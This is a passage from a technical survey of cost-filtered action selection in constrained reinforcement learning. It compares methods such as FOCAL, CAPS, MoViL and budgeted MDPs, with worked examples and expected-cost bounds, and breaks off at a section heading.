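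FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, generates candidate actions by random sampling. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress logged actions into short vectors and reconstruct them. The decoder, the half that reconstructs actions, can then turn random vectors into new actions that resemble the logged ones for the current state. FOCAL decodes 16 random vectors, keeps the actions whose worst-violation estimate Q_h is at most zero, and takes the one with the highest reward estimate. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest Q_h.

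FOCAL also varies the spread of the random vectors with the danger of the state. The spread is −V_h(s), clipped to the range from 0.1 to 1. In a state with no violation in reach, V_h is −1 and the spread is 1. The spread shrinks as V_h rises, and once V_h reaches −0.1 it stays at 0.1, so all 16 candidates are close to the decoder's central suggestion.

This reduces variety when the agent most needs a way out. The reason is that FOCAL trains the decoder to lower Q_h in states that the critic classes as infeasible, so the central suggestion should already be cautious. Keswani and colleagues compared the varying spread with fixed spreads of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 on four tasks. Only the varying spread met the cost limit on all four. The narrowest fixed spread exceeded it on two, so clustering the candidates is not enough to make an agent safe.

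The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Candidates | A candidate passes if | If none passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of actions | Every action | Q_c is within the limit | Lowest Q_c |
| CAPS | One action from each of two or more policies | Q_c plus cost so far is at most κ | Lowest Q_c |
| QPT | 50 actions from noisy reward targets | Q_c is at most the remaining cost target | Not specified |
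| FOCAL | 16 decoded samples | Q_h is at most 0 | Lowest Q_h |

All three generators learn from recorded behaviour, so they rarely suggest actions unlike those in the data. This helps an offline agent, because its critics were not trained on such actions. But the agent can also miss a better action that is absent from the data.

Generating several candidates can be fast. When Keswani and colleagues timed 1,000 steps of a simulated walking robot, FOCAL took 1.43 seconds and FISOR, the reachability method described earlier, took about 18 seconds. FISOR is slower because it builds each action by refining it repeatedly.

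### What too few candidates cost

With a small sample, the agent may find no acceptable action even though many exist. If a fraction p of the generator's suggestions would pass the filter, the probability that none of N independent samples passes is (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1, this is 66 per cent for 4 candidates, 19 per cent for 16 and 0.1 per cent for 64. In an episode of 1,000 such states, an agent with 16 candidates would fall back about 185 times by chance alone. Keswani and colleagues note that the probability of finding an acceptable action approaches 1 as the sample grows, if the critic is exact and the generator can produce such an action.

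The agent may also find an acceptable action but miss a better one. In the running example, "wait", "slow" and "fast" have costs of 0, 4 and 10 and rewards of 2, 4 and 12, so "slow" is the best choice within the limit of 5. A version of CAPS with only two policies might never consider it, because the cost policy suggests "wait" and the reward policy suggests "fast". The filter removes "fast", so the agent waits and gets a reward of 2 instead of 4. A third policy with an intermediate λ_k could suggest "slow".

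Once some candidates pass, the benefit of sampling more diminishes quickly. The best of m random samples is, on average, in the top 1/(m + 1) of everything the generator could suggest. If 8 of 16 candidates pass, the winner is on average in the top 11 per cent of the acceptable suggestions. Doubling the number of candidates improves this only to the top 6 per cent. Hu and colleagues point out that when the critics are imperfect, a larger sample also means the agent has more actions with wrong estimates to choose from.

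### When no candidate passes

F can be empty because the agent has used up its budget or because every available action is dangerous, and minimising cost is right in both cases. But F can also be empty because the generator missed the acceptable actions or because the critic overestimates their costs. The rule has no way to distinguish these causes from the first two, so it applies the same fallback and gives up reward unnecessarily.

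Results for FOCAL suggest that fallbacks are common even when the agent stays within its constraints. Keswani and colleagues recorded how often the hazard critic classed the executed action as infeasible, which can happen only if all 16 candidates failed. In two tasks with a speed limit, the agents never broke the limit in 20,000 steps, yet the critic rejected every candidate in 9 per cent of steps for a four-legged robot and 20 per cent for a swimming one. These fallbacks were not necessarily all mistakes, since some may have prevented a violation.

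The continuation policy also affects how often the agent falls back. Chemingui and colleagues tested a version of CAPS whose critics estimated each policy's reward and cost if it stayed in control. These critics often estimated that both actions would exceed the cost limit, so the agent kept falling back and earned little reward. Chemingui and colleagues attribute this to estimation errors. But the definition probably explains part of the effect, since a reward policy incurs more cost if it stays in control than if it hands over to the cost policy after one action.

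If sampling is the likely cause, the agent can draw again before it gives up. In the example with p = 0.1, a second batch of 16 reduces the probability of an empty set from 19 to 3 per cent. Drawing again does not help if the budget is already overspent.

The safety of the lowest-cost candidate also depends on which candidates are in the set. CAPS always includes the action from its cost policy, which is trained to keep cost low. FOCAL depends on at least one of its 16 samples being cautious. QPT's published selection rule doesn't specify an action for a step at which all 50 candidates exceed the cost target, so anyone who deploys the method has to add one.

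### Proposing one action and correcting it

Related methods, called propose-then-correct, reverse the order. A reward-seeking policy first proposes one action, and the agent replaces that action only if its estimated cost or risk is too high.

Two methods from 2020 established this approach in deep reinforcement learning. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues introduced SQRL in *Learning to be Safe*. Their agent first trains a safety critic, which estimates the probability of a future failure, and then uses it while learning a new task. The agent samples actions from the task policy and rejects those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. It chooses among the rest according to the task policy's probabilities, whereas cost-filtered selection would take the action with the highest reward estimate. *Recovery RL*, by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, separates the task from safety further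 by using two policies. One pursues the task, and the other, trained only to reduce risk, takes over whenever the safety critic rejects the first policy's proposed action.

Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), by Wang and Zhang, is a recent offline version. Wang and Zhang take the recorded episodes with a cost of at most 10, keep the 20% with the highest returns, and train the task policy to imitate them. When the task policy proposes an action, two networks estimate the probability that it causes no violation and leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe, using the sets of safe states described in the previous section. If the lower of the two estimates is at least 0.99, the agent executes the proposal. Otherwise, it generates nine slightly altered versions of the proposal and executes whichever of the ten actions has the lowest Q_c.

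The correction step in MoViL executes the candidate action with the lowest Q_c without testing it first. The original proposal is one of the ten candidates, so if it has the lowest Q_c, the agent executes the action it just rejected. Because the step ranks candidates by cost alone, it may also pass over an altered version that would have met the 0.99 threshold. MoViL has no reward critic, so it could not identify the most useful of the acceptable actions.

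The running example shows the consequences. Suppose that an agent tests its proposal against the limit of 5 and replaces a rejected one with the lowest-cost action:

| Proposed action | Propose-then-correct takes | Reward | Cost-filtered selection takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Wait | 2 | Slow | 4 |
| Slow | Slow | 4 | Slow | 4 |
| Wait | Wait | 2 | Slow | 4 |

If the proposal is "fast", propose-then-correct switches to "wait", the most cautious action, even though "slow" is acceptable. If the proposal is "wait", it passes the test, and the agent never considers a better action. Cost-filtered selection always chooses "slow" because it does not depend on a proposal.

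When CAPS has only two policies, it works essentially like Recovery RL, with the cost policy as the recovery policy. If the reward policy's action passes the cost filter, the agent normally takes it because it has the higher reward estimate. If it fails, the agent takes the cost policy's action, either because that action passes or as the fallback. Any advantage of cost-filtered selection over Recovery RL therefore comes from candidates between these two extremes.

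Propose-then-correct also has practical advantages. An engineer can add it to a tested policy, and the policy's behaviour changes only where the safety critic rates the proposed action unsafe. In most steps the agent evaluates a single action. The correction does not use a reward critic, so errors in one cannot affect it.

Leaving a good policy alone can also be safer than constant caution. Wang and Zhang compared MoViL with an agent that always took the candidate action with the lowest estimated cost. On average across eight simulated tasks, this agent earned much less reward than MoViL and also incurred more cost. A plausible explanation is that the cost critic's estimates assume the agent will behave like the drivers in the data after one cautious action, when in fact it keeps choosing the lowest-cost action. It also acts on the critic's errors at every step, whereas MoViL uses this critic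 only after rejecting a proposal.

### Lexicographic thresholds, an older form of the rule

The four steps are a modern version of the lexicographic ordering that Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári used in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998). A dictionary orders words this way, sorting them by their first letter and using the second only to break ties. An agent that applied this ordering directly to cost and reward would always take the action with the lowest cost, and would use reward only to choose between actions with exactly the same cost. In the running example, it would wait no matter how high the limit was.

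Thresholded lexicographic ordering avoids this by treating all values on the acceptable side of a threshold as equal. For a cost with limit b, it gives each action the pair

$$\big(\max\{Q_c(s,a),\,b\},\ -Q_r(s,a)\big)$$

and takes the action whose pair comes first when sorted from low to high. With a limit of 5, the pairs are (5, −2) for "wait", (5, −4) for "slow" and (10, −12) for "fast". The first two tie on cost, and the higher reward puts "slow" ahead.

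This single comparison includes the fallback. If every action exceeds the limit, the maximum leaves all the costs unchanged, so the rule picks the action with the lowest cost. If several actions share the lowest cost, it picks the one with the highest reward. This improves slightly on the fallback in CAPS, which does not specify how to break such ties. An agent that has exceeded its cost budget but is now in a harmless part of the environment could therefore return to its task, if the critic gives all the harmless actions the same cost. A neural network rarely produces exact ties, so in practice the designer would have to treat costs within a small margin as equal.

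The ordering also extends to several limits, such as one on collisions and one on battery use. The agent compares actions by collisions first, then battery use, then reward. If no action meets both limits, the agent gives priority to the collision limit. A filter that requires both would reject every action and give no indication of which limit to break.

Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (2006) addresses the constrained problem directly. The constraint can limit either the average total cost or the probability that a single episode's cost exceeds a threshold. Deep networks later made it possible to estimate both quantities when there are too many states and actions to list.

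### Filtering inside the learning update

An agent that filters out unsafe actions only when it acts, and not while it learns, can head towards rewards it will never be allowed to collect. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an example where an unsafe path would give a return of 3. An agent that filters only at execution gets 1, while one that also filters during learning gets 2.

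A road with two junctions gives the same numbers. At the first junction, turning right earns a reward of 2, and turning left leads to a second junction, where an unsafe action earns 3 and a safe one earns 1. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard method for learning a reward critic, calculates values as if the agent will later take the action with the highest estimate, so it values the left turn at 3. The left turn passes the filter because a safe action is still available afterwards. At the second junction, the filter removes the unsafe action, so the agent takes the safe one and earns 1.

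The remedy is to apply the filter to the next state as well when updating the reward critic. With F(s′) as the set of actions that pass in state s′, the target becomes

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'\in F(s')}Q_r(s',a')\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_r(s',a').$$

The left turn now has a value of 1, because the critic's target excludes the unsafe action. The agent turns right and gets 2. It can still learn from recordings of unsafe actions, but their rewards don't affect the value estimates for earlier actions. If F(s′) is empty, the target should use the value of the fallback action, since the agent would take that action.

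Kalweit and colleagues applied this to lane changes on a motorway, with constraints on safety, comfort and keeping to the right. Some of these constraints apply only to the next action, while others apply to estimates of what will happen over a fixed number of steps if the agent follows its current policy.

Recovery RL instead addresses the same problem in the task policy's training data. When the recovery policy overrides a proposed action, Recovery RL stores that action with the outcome of the action that replaced it. The task policy therefore learns that proposing the unsafe action at the second junction earns 1, even though taking it would have earned 3.

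A filter based on the remaining budget makes the correct update harder, because the actions that pass in s′ depend on how much the agent has already spent. Suppose the agent has a budget of 5 and chooses first among the three actions of the running example, then between waiting, for a reward of 2, and sprinting, for a reward of 10 at a cost of 5. An unfiltered reward critic values "slow" at 4 + 10 = 14 and "wait" at 2 + 10 = 12, so the agent takes "slow". This leaves a budget of 1, so the agent can't sprint and finishes with 4 + 2 = 6. If it had waited first, it could have sprinted and finished with 12. To learn this, the reward critic needs the remaining budget as an input, so that it can value the second decision at 10 with 5 units left and at 2 with 1 unit left.

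The choice of cost critic affects whether this kind of learning is stable. A critic for the least-cost policy does not depend on the filter, so once it is accurate, the set F(s′) stays fixed while the reward critic learns. A critic for the filtered agent's cost is circular, because it determines which actions pass the filter, and those actions determine the costs it must predict. Near the limit, a tiny change in estimated cost can greatly change the reward critic's target. If the estimated cost of the unsafe action at the second junction moves from 4.99 to 5.01, the target for turning left falls from 3 to 1.

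CAPS and QPT do not include the filter in the reward update. CAPS omits it because the limit is adjustable. Chemingui and colleagues train the critics once and let the operator choose κ afterwards, but a filtered update requires κ, or the remaining budget, during training. QPT makes high-cost actions less attractive while training its transformer, but its reward critic is trained on the single action that the transformer proposes for the next state, which may differ from the action that the filter later selects from 50 candidates. CPQ, an earlier offline method, does include the filter. According to Chemingui and colleagues, it updates its reward estimates using only state-action pairs it classifies as safe, and it needs a separate training run for every cost limit.

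## What the rule guarantees when the estimates are exact

Even when both critics are exact, cost-filtered selection can exceed the cost limit because outcomes vary by chance. It can also earn less reward than a limit on average cost allows, because it never chooses at random. Neither problem comes from learning, so more data or a bigger network would not fix them. The known repairs change how the agent tracks its budget or let it choose randomly among actions.

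### A bound on the expected cost

Chemingui and colleagues prove a bound for the rule in CAPS, which switches between trained policies. The proof assumes an exact cost critic for the least-cost policy and a candidate set that always includes that policy's action. Let V*_t(s) be the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from state s at step t until the last step, T, and let b be the remaining budget. The rule then always picks an action with

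$$Q_c(s,a)\le\max\{V^{*}_t(s),\,b\}.$$

The agent takes an action with Q_c ≤ b if any candidate is within the budget, and otherwise takes the least-cost action, which has Q_c = V*_t(s). Chemingui and colleagues call every policy with this property κ-admissible. The condition does not depend on the reward critic, so the bound holds however wrong the reward estimates are.

The condition alone does not settle what the agent will spend, because after action a it applies the filter again and may choose something more expensive than the least-cost policy would. The theorem limits how much this can add. It uses a number ε, which measures how much the next state can matter. For each action in each state, take the possible next states and find the gap between the highest and the lowest V* among them. The largest such gap anywhere in the system is ε. If V^π_t(s) is the expected cost that the agent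 will actually incur from step t onwards, then

$$V^{\pi}_t(s)\le\max\{V^{*}_t(s),\,b\}+(T-t)\,\varepsilon .$$

When some policy can finish within the remaining budget b, the maximum is b, and the agent goes over budget by at most ε times the number of remaining steps, on average. When no policy can, the maximum is V*, the least possible cost, and the agent exceeds V* by at most the same amount, on average.

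The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. At step T the agent has no choices left that affect cost, so the bound holds. Now suppose it holds from step t + 1 onwards, and write M for max{V*_t(s), b}. The agent pays a cost c and lands in state s′ with a budget of b − c. By assumption, its expected cost from there is at most max{V*(s′), b − c} + (T − t − 1)ε. Adding the c it has just paid gives

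$$\max\{c+V^{*}(s'),\,b\}+(T-t-1)\,\varepsilon .$$

The average of c + V*(s′) over the possible next states equals Q_c(s,a), which is at most M. The values of V* at these states differ by at most ε, so none is more than ε above their average. So c + V*(s′) is at most M + ε whichever state the agent reaches, and the total is at most M + (T − t)ε.

In a deterministic system each action has only one possible next state, so ε = 0 and the extra term disappears. The agent then stays within its limit in every episode, not just on average, whenever the limit is achievable from the starting state. This also follows directly from the rule. An action passes only if c + V*(s′) ≤ b, so the remaining budget, b − c, is always enough for the least-cost policy. At least one candidate therefore passes at every later step, and the agent never needs its fallback.

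When chance is involved, the bound can be too loose to use. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.1 permits an excess of 100, while Chemingui and colleagues test CAPS with limits between 5 and 80. They suggest that a designer who can estimate ε should choose a stricter κ to compensate. If the true limit is 20 over 1,000 steps, the stricter κ is positive only if ε is below 0.02. They say ε is small in most of their benchmark environments but give no measured value.

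Averaging over the next states more carefully improves the constant. The proof assumes the worst next state at every step, although the agent reaches that state only some of the time. A random quantity with a range of ε exceeds its mean by at most ε/4 on average, and it reaches this maximum when it takes two equally likely values. Using this in the same induction replaces (T − t)ε with (T − t)ε/4. The bound on the excess still grows with the length of the episode, and the next example shows that this is unavoidable.

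### Spending the same budget twice

A robot has a cost limit of 5 and has incurred no cost so far. It can save time by crossing a wet floor. With probability 0.9 it gets across and can finish the episode at no cost. With probability 0.1 it slides into some shelving and cannot finish for less than 50. The exact estimate for crossing is

$$Q_c=0.9\times0+0.1\times50=5,$$

so the action passes. If the robot gets across, its remaining budget is still 5, and it comes to a shortcut that earns more reward for a cost of 5. The shortcut passes too, so the robot takes it. The expected total cost is

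$$0.9\times5+0.1\times50=9.5,$$

almost twice the limit.

The crossing alone has an estimated cost of 5, which is the whole budget. That estimate is correct only if the robot incurs no cost in the nine episodes out of ten in which it doesn't slip. But in those episodes it goes on to take the shortcut, which costs 5, so it uses the same 5 units to cover both the risk of slipping and the shortcut. Tracking the remaining budget does not prevent this, because the robot subtracts the costs it has incurred and not the risks it has taken.

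The excess can grow well beyond 9.5. For example, a series of wet floors could replace the shortcut, each optional and rewarding, with any slip ending the episode at a cost of 50. A robot that has not slipped yet has its full budget at every floor, so it crosses them all. Its expected cost after n floors is 50(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is 5 for one floor, 9.5 for two and 32.6 for ten. Any bound of this kind should therefore include the number of steps.

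Chemingui and colleagues acknowledge that a transition with a tiny chance of an enormous cost can undermine the guarantee. In the example, ε is 50, so their theorem allows an expected cost of at least 55, which makes it correct but of no practical help.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

In the running example, "wait", "slow" and "fast" have costs of 0, 4 and 10 and rewards of 2, 4 and 12. With a limit of 5, the rule picks "slow" and earns 4. An agent that chooses between "wait" and "fast" with equal probability earns 7 on average, and its average cost of 5 meets the CMDP limit. The rule cannot find this policy because it tests each action separately and rejects "fast", whereas the CMDP constraint applies only to the average cost.

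Each action can be drawn as a point on a graph, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. An agent can reach any point on the straight line between two actions by mixing them. Mixing "wait" and "fast" can earn a reward of 6 at a cost of 4, which is 2 more reward than "slow" earns at the same cost. "Slow" is therefore never worth choosing in this example under an average limit.

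The same picture works for longer episodes if each point stands for a whole deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same situation. Mixtures of policies fill the area between the points, and the best policy within the limit lies on the upper edge of that area. If the limit cuts the edge between two corners, the agent needs to mix only the two policies at those corners. No mixture is necessary when the policy with the highest reward already meets the limit. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) cites a theorem from Beutler and Ross (1985) for the result that solutions are mixtures of two deterministic policies. It traces the constrained setting to the same work and to Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999).

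The reward that the rule gives up can be arbitrarily large. If "fast" earned 1,002 instead of 12, the coin toss would earn 502 on average and the rule would still earn 4.

However, the coin toss costs 10 in half of all episodes. If every episode must stay within 5, "fast" is never acceptable, and the rule correctly chooses "slow", the best action left. Whether the rule wastes reward in the running example therefore depends on whether the designer meant the limit to apply to every episode. More generally, the rule is optimal for a limit on every episode in a deterministic system, as long as the candidate set contains every action and the reward critic takes the remaining budget as an input and applies the filter to later actions.

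*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the same gap. An agent with a cost limit of 4 chooses among three routes. Two of them cost 5 and earn 8, and the third costs 3 and earns 3. If the limit applies to every episode, the agent must always take the third route and earn 3. For a limit on the average cost, Jiang and colleagues require each route to have a probability of at least 0.1, and their policy takes each expensive route a tenth of the time. It earns 4 on average, at an average cost of 3.4 (they print 3.8, but the costs in their example give 3.4). Without the minimum probability, the agent could take an expensive route half the time, which would earn 5.5 on average at an average cost of exactly 4.

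### Choosing the next budget along with the action

Boutilier and Lu introduced budgeted Markov decision processes in 2016. The agent takes a budget as input and chooses the budget for the next step, instead of just subtracting the cost it has incurred. Their algorithm needs a finite set of states and known transition probabilities, because it lists the possible next states and sorts them by how much value they offer relative to their cost.

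In the wet-floor example, the average weights the safe outcome's budget by 0.9 and the slip's by 0.1. The slip needs a budget of 50, which adds 0.1 × 50 = 5 to the average and uses the entire budget of 5. Nothing is left for the safe outcome, so the robot may cross but must then skip the shortcut.

Carrara and colleagues extend the idea to continuous states and unknown probabilities. Their policy outputs an action and a next budget, which applies in whatever state the action leads to. The cost critic scores the pair by the expected cost of taking the action and then acting under that budget. Suppose a robot takes the least-cost action when its budget is too small. Crossing with a next budget of 5 has an expected cost of 9.5, because the critic now includes the cost of the shortcut, so the robot rejects it. Crossing with a next budget of 0 has an expected cost of 5 and is allowed. The next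 budget need not be used up, and only the expected cost counts.

The method also recovers the reward lost by never mixing. It plots the reward and cost estimates of all the pairs and finds the upper edge described above. It then looks for the two neighbouring corners whose costs, q₁ and q₂, lie on either side of the budget β, and takes the more expensive one with probability

$$p=\frac{\beta-q_1}{q_2-q_1}.$$

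In the running example the corners are "wait" and "fast", so p = (5 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 1/2 and the agent earns 7. If the pair with the highest reward is within the budget, the agent takes that pair.

This flexibility makes it less certain that learning will converge. Carrara and colleagues prove that their update is not a contraction in any problem with at least two actions, because it can move two slightly different sets of estimates arbitrarily far apart. The estimates converged in their experiments, and the researchers conjecture that this happens whenever reward rises by less than 1/γ − 1 units per extra unit of cost. With γ = 0.99 that limit is about 0.01. In the running example, reward differs by 1 unit per unit of cost between "wait" and "fast", which is about a hundred times the limit. Even if the conjecture is true, it covers few problems with a serious conflict between reward and cost.

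Carrara and colleagues tested the method on a simulated dialogue system and on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. In the driving task, the reward grew with speed, and the cost was the share of the episode that the car spent in the opposite lane. A single trained model did almost as well as a set of ten, each trained with its own fixed penalty on cost. The dialogue system stayed within all its budgets, but the car still spent about 10 per cent of the time in the opposite lane when its budget was zero. Carrara and colleagues attribute this to underestimated costs, which may come from the neural network or from using sampled next states instead of true averages.

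### A budget that follows the outcome

A simpler repair keeps the filter and changes only the subtraction. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, add the budget to the state and update it after each step to

$$b'=V^{*}(s')+\frac{b-Q_c(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The difference b − Q_c(s,a) is the slack, the part of the budget that the chosen action does not need. The budget at each next state is that state's least achievable cost plus this slack. If γ = 1 and the environment is deterministic, V*(s′) equals Q_c(s,a) − c, and the update reduces to b′ = b − c.

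For the wet floor, the slack is 5 − 5 = 0. With γ = 1, the two ways of updating the budget compare as follows:

| Outcome of crossing | Probability | Budget after subtraction | Cost incurred | Budget after soft update | Cost incurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets across | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slips | 0.1 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Average | | 5 | 9.5 | 5 | 5 |

Subtraction allows 5 units of cost to a robot that needs none and 5 to a robot that needs 50. The soft update allows the first robot no cost, so the expected cost equals the limit.

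Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy that stays inside this filter has an expected cost no higher than its budget, with no ε term. The reason is short. An exact critic satisfies Q_c(s,a) = c + γ𝔼[V*(s′)]. Putting this into the update gives

$$c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b']=b,$$

so on average the budget falls by exactly the cost incurred. An action passes only if its slack is zero or more, which means that b′ is at least V*(s′) and some action will pass at the next step as well. The budget therefore never goes below zero, and the agent cannot spend more than it started with on average. The starting budget follows the same pattern. An episode that begins in a difficult state gets a larger budget than one that begins in an easy state, and the average over starting states equals the limit. The limit must be achievable for the proof to apply.

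To train the reward critic, Brahmanage and Kumar add two budgets to the states in each logged step. They draw the first at random between Q_c(s,a) and the highest possible cost, and calculate the next one. An operator can then change the limit without retraining.

The soft update gives the same slack to every outcome, which can waste it. Suppose an agent with a budget of 5 is equally likely to reach either of two states, and can finish from both at no cost. In the first state, incurring a cost of 10 would earn a reward of 100. In the second, incurring a cost would earn nothing. The soft update gives each state a budget of 5, so the agent can never earn the 100. A budgeted policy could carry forward a budget of 10 and use it only in the first state, earning an average reward of 50 at an average cost of 5.

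The update also does not recover the reward from mixing actions. Every action with a positive probability must pass the filter by itself, so the agent still rejects "fast" in the running example and earns 4. Brahmanage and Kumar say that in stochastic systems the restriction may be stricter than the CMDP requires. In a grid world where moves did not always go as intended, they compared their policy with the true optimum, which they calculated from the known probabilities. Both met the cost limit, but their policy earned slightly less, and the gap closed as the moves became more reliable. The gap need not close in general, since nothing in the running example is random and the loss is still 3.

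A guarantee on average cost also allows some episodes with very high costs. The robot that slips has a budget of 50 under a limit of 5, and may use all of it. Sauté RL (Sootla and colleagues, 2022) also adds the budget to the state, but does so to keep every episode within the limit. According to Jiang and colleagues, the agent receives an infinitely bad reward once its accumulated cost exceeds the limit. The robot would then never cross the wet floor, because one crossing in ten ends at a cost of 50. Brahmanage and Kumar point out that Sauté RL has to run in the environment to track its budgets, so it does not suit learning from a fixed dataset.

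Jiang and colleagues themselves use a finite penalty. Their agent's state also includes its accumulated cost, and the agent loses w times the episode's total cost, but only in episodes that exceed the limit. They prove that a large enough w makes the best policy meet the average limit, and that an infinite w amounts to a limit on every episode. In the running example, "fast" is worth 12 − 10w and "slow" keeps its full reward of 4. The agent takes "fast", which breaks the limit, if w is below 0.8, and "slow", which cost-filtered selection also chooses, if w is above 0.8. No value of w makes the coin toss better than both. The value of w from their theorem is 8 here, ten times what the agent needs.

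### Adding a small critic error

Chemingui and colleagues omit the extension of their theorem to imperfect critics, which they describe as straightforward. If every cost estimate is within e of the true value, an action that passes the filter has a true cost of at most b + e. The fallback has a true cost of at most V* + 2e, because the agent may underestimate the cost of the action it takes by e and overestimate the cost of the best one by e. Using the larger error, 2e, at each step of the induction changes the extra term to (T − t)(ε + 2e). Even in a deterministic system, where ε = 0, an error of 0.01 per estimate can allow an excess cost of 20 over 1,000 steps.

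Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, work out such a bound in full for robot hands that continue to learn after offline training. Their agent has a fixed guide policy, trained on recorded data, and an online policy that is still learning. During the opening steps of an episode, each policy proposes an action, and a cost critic estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the online policy. The agent takes the guide's action if its estimated cost is within the remaining budget and exceeds that of the online action by at most a margin ζ. Otherwise it takes the online action if that is within the budget. If neither action is within the budget, it takes the one with the lower estimated cost. The agent does not use reward estimates to choose between the two actions.

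For any action that passes the budget test, the cost so far plus the true expected cost to come is at most κ + e, provided the online policy really does take over. A second bound covers the whole episode. Let H_g be the largest number of opening steps in which the guide may act, with the actual number drawn evenly from 0 to H_g. Without discounting, the bound of Yu, Zhou and colleagues becomes

$$[J_c(\pi)-\kappa]_{+}\le[J_c(\pi_o)-\kappa]_{+}+(\zeta+2e)\,\frac{H_g}{2},$$

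where π is the combined policy, π_o is the online policy alone, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The 2e appears for the same reason as before, since the critic may underestimate the guide's action and overestimate the online one. With H_g = 100, ζ = 0 and e = 0.1, the last term is 10, a third of the limit of 30 that they use in their experiments.

This bound has no ε because it compares the combined policy with the online policy, not with the limit. At each step the guide may add at most ζ + 2e to the cost the online policy would have incurred from the same state, and these additions sum. The proof of the episode bound uses the comparison between the two actions but not the budget test. In the wet-floor example, suppose the online policy always avoids cost and the guide takes every risk. With exact estimates and ζ = 0, the agent rejects the crossing even though it fits the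 budget. With ζ = 5, the agent accepts both the crossing and the shortcut, and the expected cost is again 9.5 if the guide is eligible at both decisions.

The comparison is useful only if the online policy is itself safe. That policy starts untrained, so its own excess may be large in the early episodes, when the agent relies on the guide most. The budget test seems to matter in practice at that stage. When Yu, Zhou and colleagues switched it off, the agent took longer to meet the cost limit and earned no more reward. They also extend the bound to policies that change mid-episode. This adds a term for every update that raises the online policy's expected cost, and an accurate critic does not limit that term.

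## Errors in the cost estimate and how they are corrected

The last bounds in the previous section assume that every cost estimate lies within a fixed distance of the true cost. Learned critics don't guarantee this, and training tends to push their estimates below the true costs. The filter then accepts the unsafe actions whose costs the critic underestimates most. The usual corrections raise the estimates, so they can remove safe actions along with unsafe ones.

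### Reward needs the right order, cost the right level

The agent uses reward estimates only to rank the actions that pass the cost filter, so a reward critic can be wrong about every value and still lead to the right choice. The cost critic's values need to be more accurate because the agent compares them with a limit. An error changes which actions pass only if it puts an estimate on the wrong side of that limit. With a limit of 5, an action with a cost of 40 is still rejected if the critic estimates 30, but an unsafe action with a cost of 5.2 passes if the critic estimates 4.9. If the limit is the remaining budget, the critic must be accurate over the whole range from κ down to zero. The fallback only needs the critic to rank costs correctly.

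Chemingui and colleagues tested how much each critic matters in CAPS, which switches between a reward policy and a cost policy. They used fitted Q evaluation, a technique that predicts the total reward or cost of a given policy if it stays in control. Replacing both critics this way made the agent fall back too often, as described earlier. In another variant they replaced only the reward critic. Averaging their scores over all 38 benchmark tasks gives these results:

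| Critics | Average normalised reward | Average normalised cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 0.69 | 34 |
| Reward critic replaced | 0.39 | 0.70 | 33 |
| Both critics replaced | 0.31 | 0.48 | 34 |

Replacing the reward critic lowered the average reward by about 5 per cent, and replacing both critics lowered it by 23 per cent. The agent became more cautious, using less than half of its allowance on average, but it was no more reliable and still exceeded the limit on four tasks. On one of these, a simulated drone task, its cost was 3.6 times the limit, compared with 2.2 times for the original.

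Chemingui and colleagues suggest that the new reward critics could still rank the better action higher without precise values, whereas the safety check requires precision. The experiment supports this, but it was an easy test for the reward critic because two policies give it only one pair of actions to compare, and the reward policy's action is usually the better one. Ranking 50 similar candidates would leave many more chances for error. The swap also changed what the cost critic predicts, so the lost reward is probably not all due to inaccuracy.

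### Why cost estimates tend to be too low

A critic for the least-cost policy uses the lowest estimate among the next actions as its target. This makes it too optimistic even if its errors are zero on average. Let the true costs of the actions be q₁ to qₙ, with a random error εᵢ in each estimate, and let m be the action with the lowest true cost. The lowest estimate cannot be higher than the estimate for m, so

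$$\min_i\,(q_i+\varepsilon_i)\le q_m+\varepsilon_m .$$

Taking averages removes ε_m and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i\,(q_i+\varepsilon_i)\big]\le q_m=\min_i q_i .$$

For example, suppose two actions both cost 3, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The lower of the two estimates is 2 in three cases out of four and 4 in the fourth, so its average is 2.5. The bias grows with the number of actions. With ten actions of equal cost and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate is about 1.5 too low on average.

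Bootstrapping then carries the error back to earlier states, where each minimum adds its own bias. Suppose each minimum is only 0.05 too low, on top of the error from later states. With γ = 0.99, the underestimate in a long episode builds up to 0.99 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 5, which is the entire limit in the running example.

Many agents use a neural network to propose actions, so they do not take an explicit minimum. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that the bias appears there too. When such an agent exceeds its cost limit, training shifts its policy towards actions with lower cost estimates, and some of those estimates are low only by mistake. To measure the effect, they trained agents with two established methods, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PID Lagrangian, and compared the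 critics' predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods consistently underestimated cost by a large margin in the environments tested.

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in a Lagrangian method that learns from stored experience. They used averages over 100 episodes. They expect the problem to be worse for such methods because earlier versions of the policy collected much of the data. Their agent also exceeded its cost limit.

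An agent that keeps interacting with its environment can partly correct an underestimated cost, because the low estimate leads it to take the action and observe the real cost. An overestimate leads it to avoid the action, so the error may last. An offline agent gets no such feedback during training, so an underestimate for an untried action can remain until deployment.

### How selection favours underestimated actions

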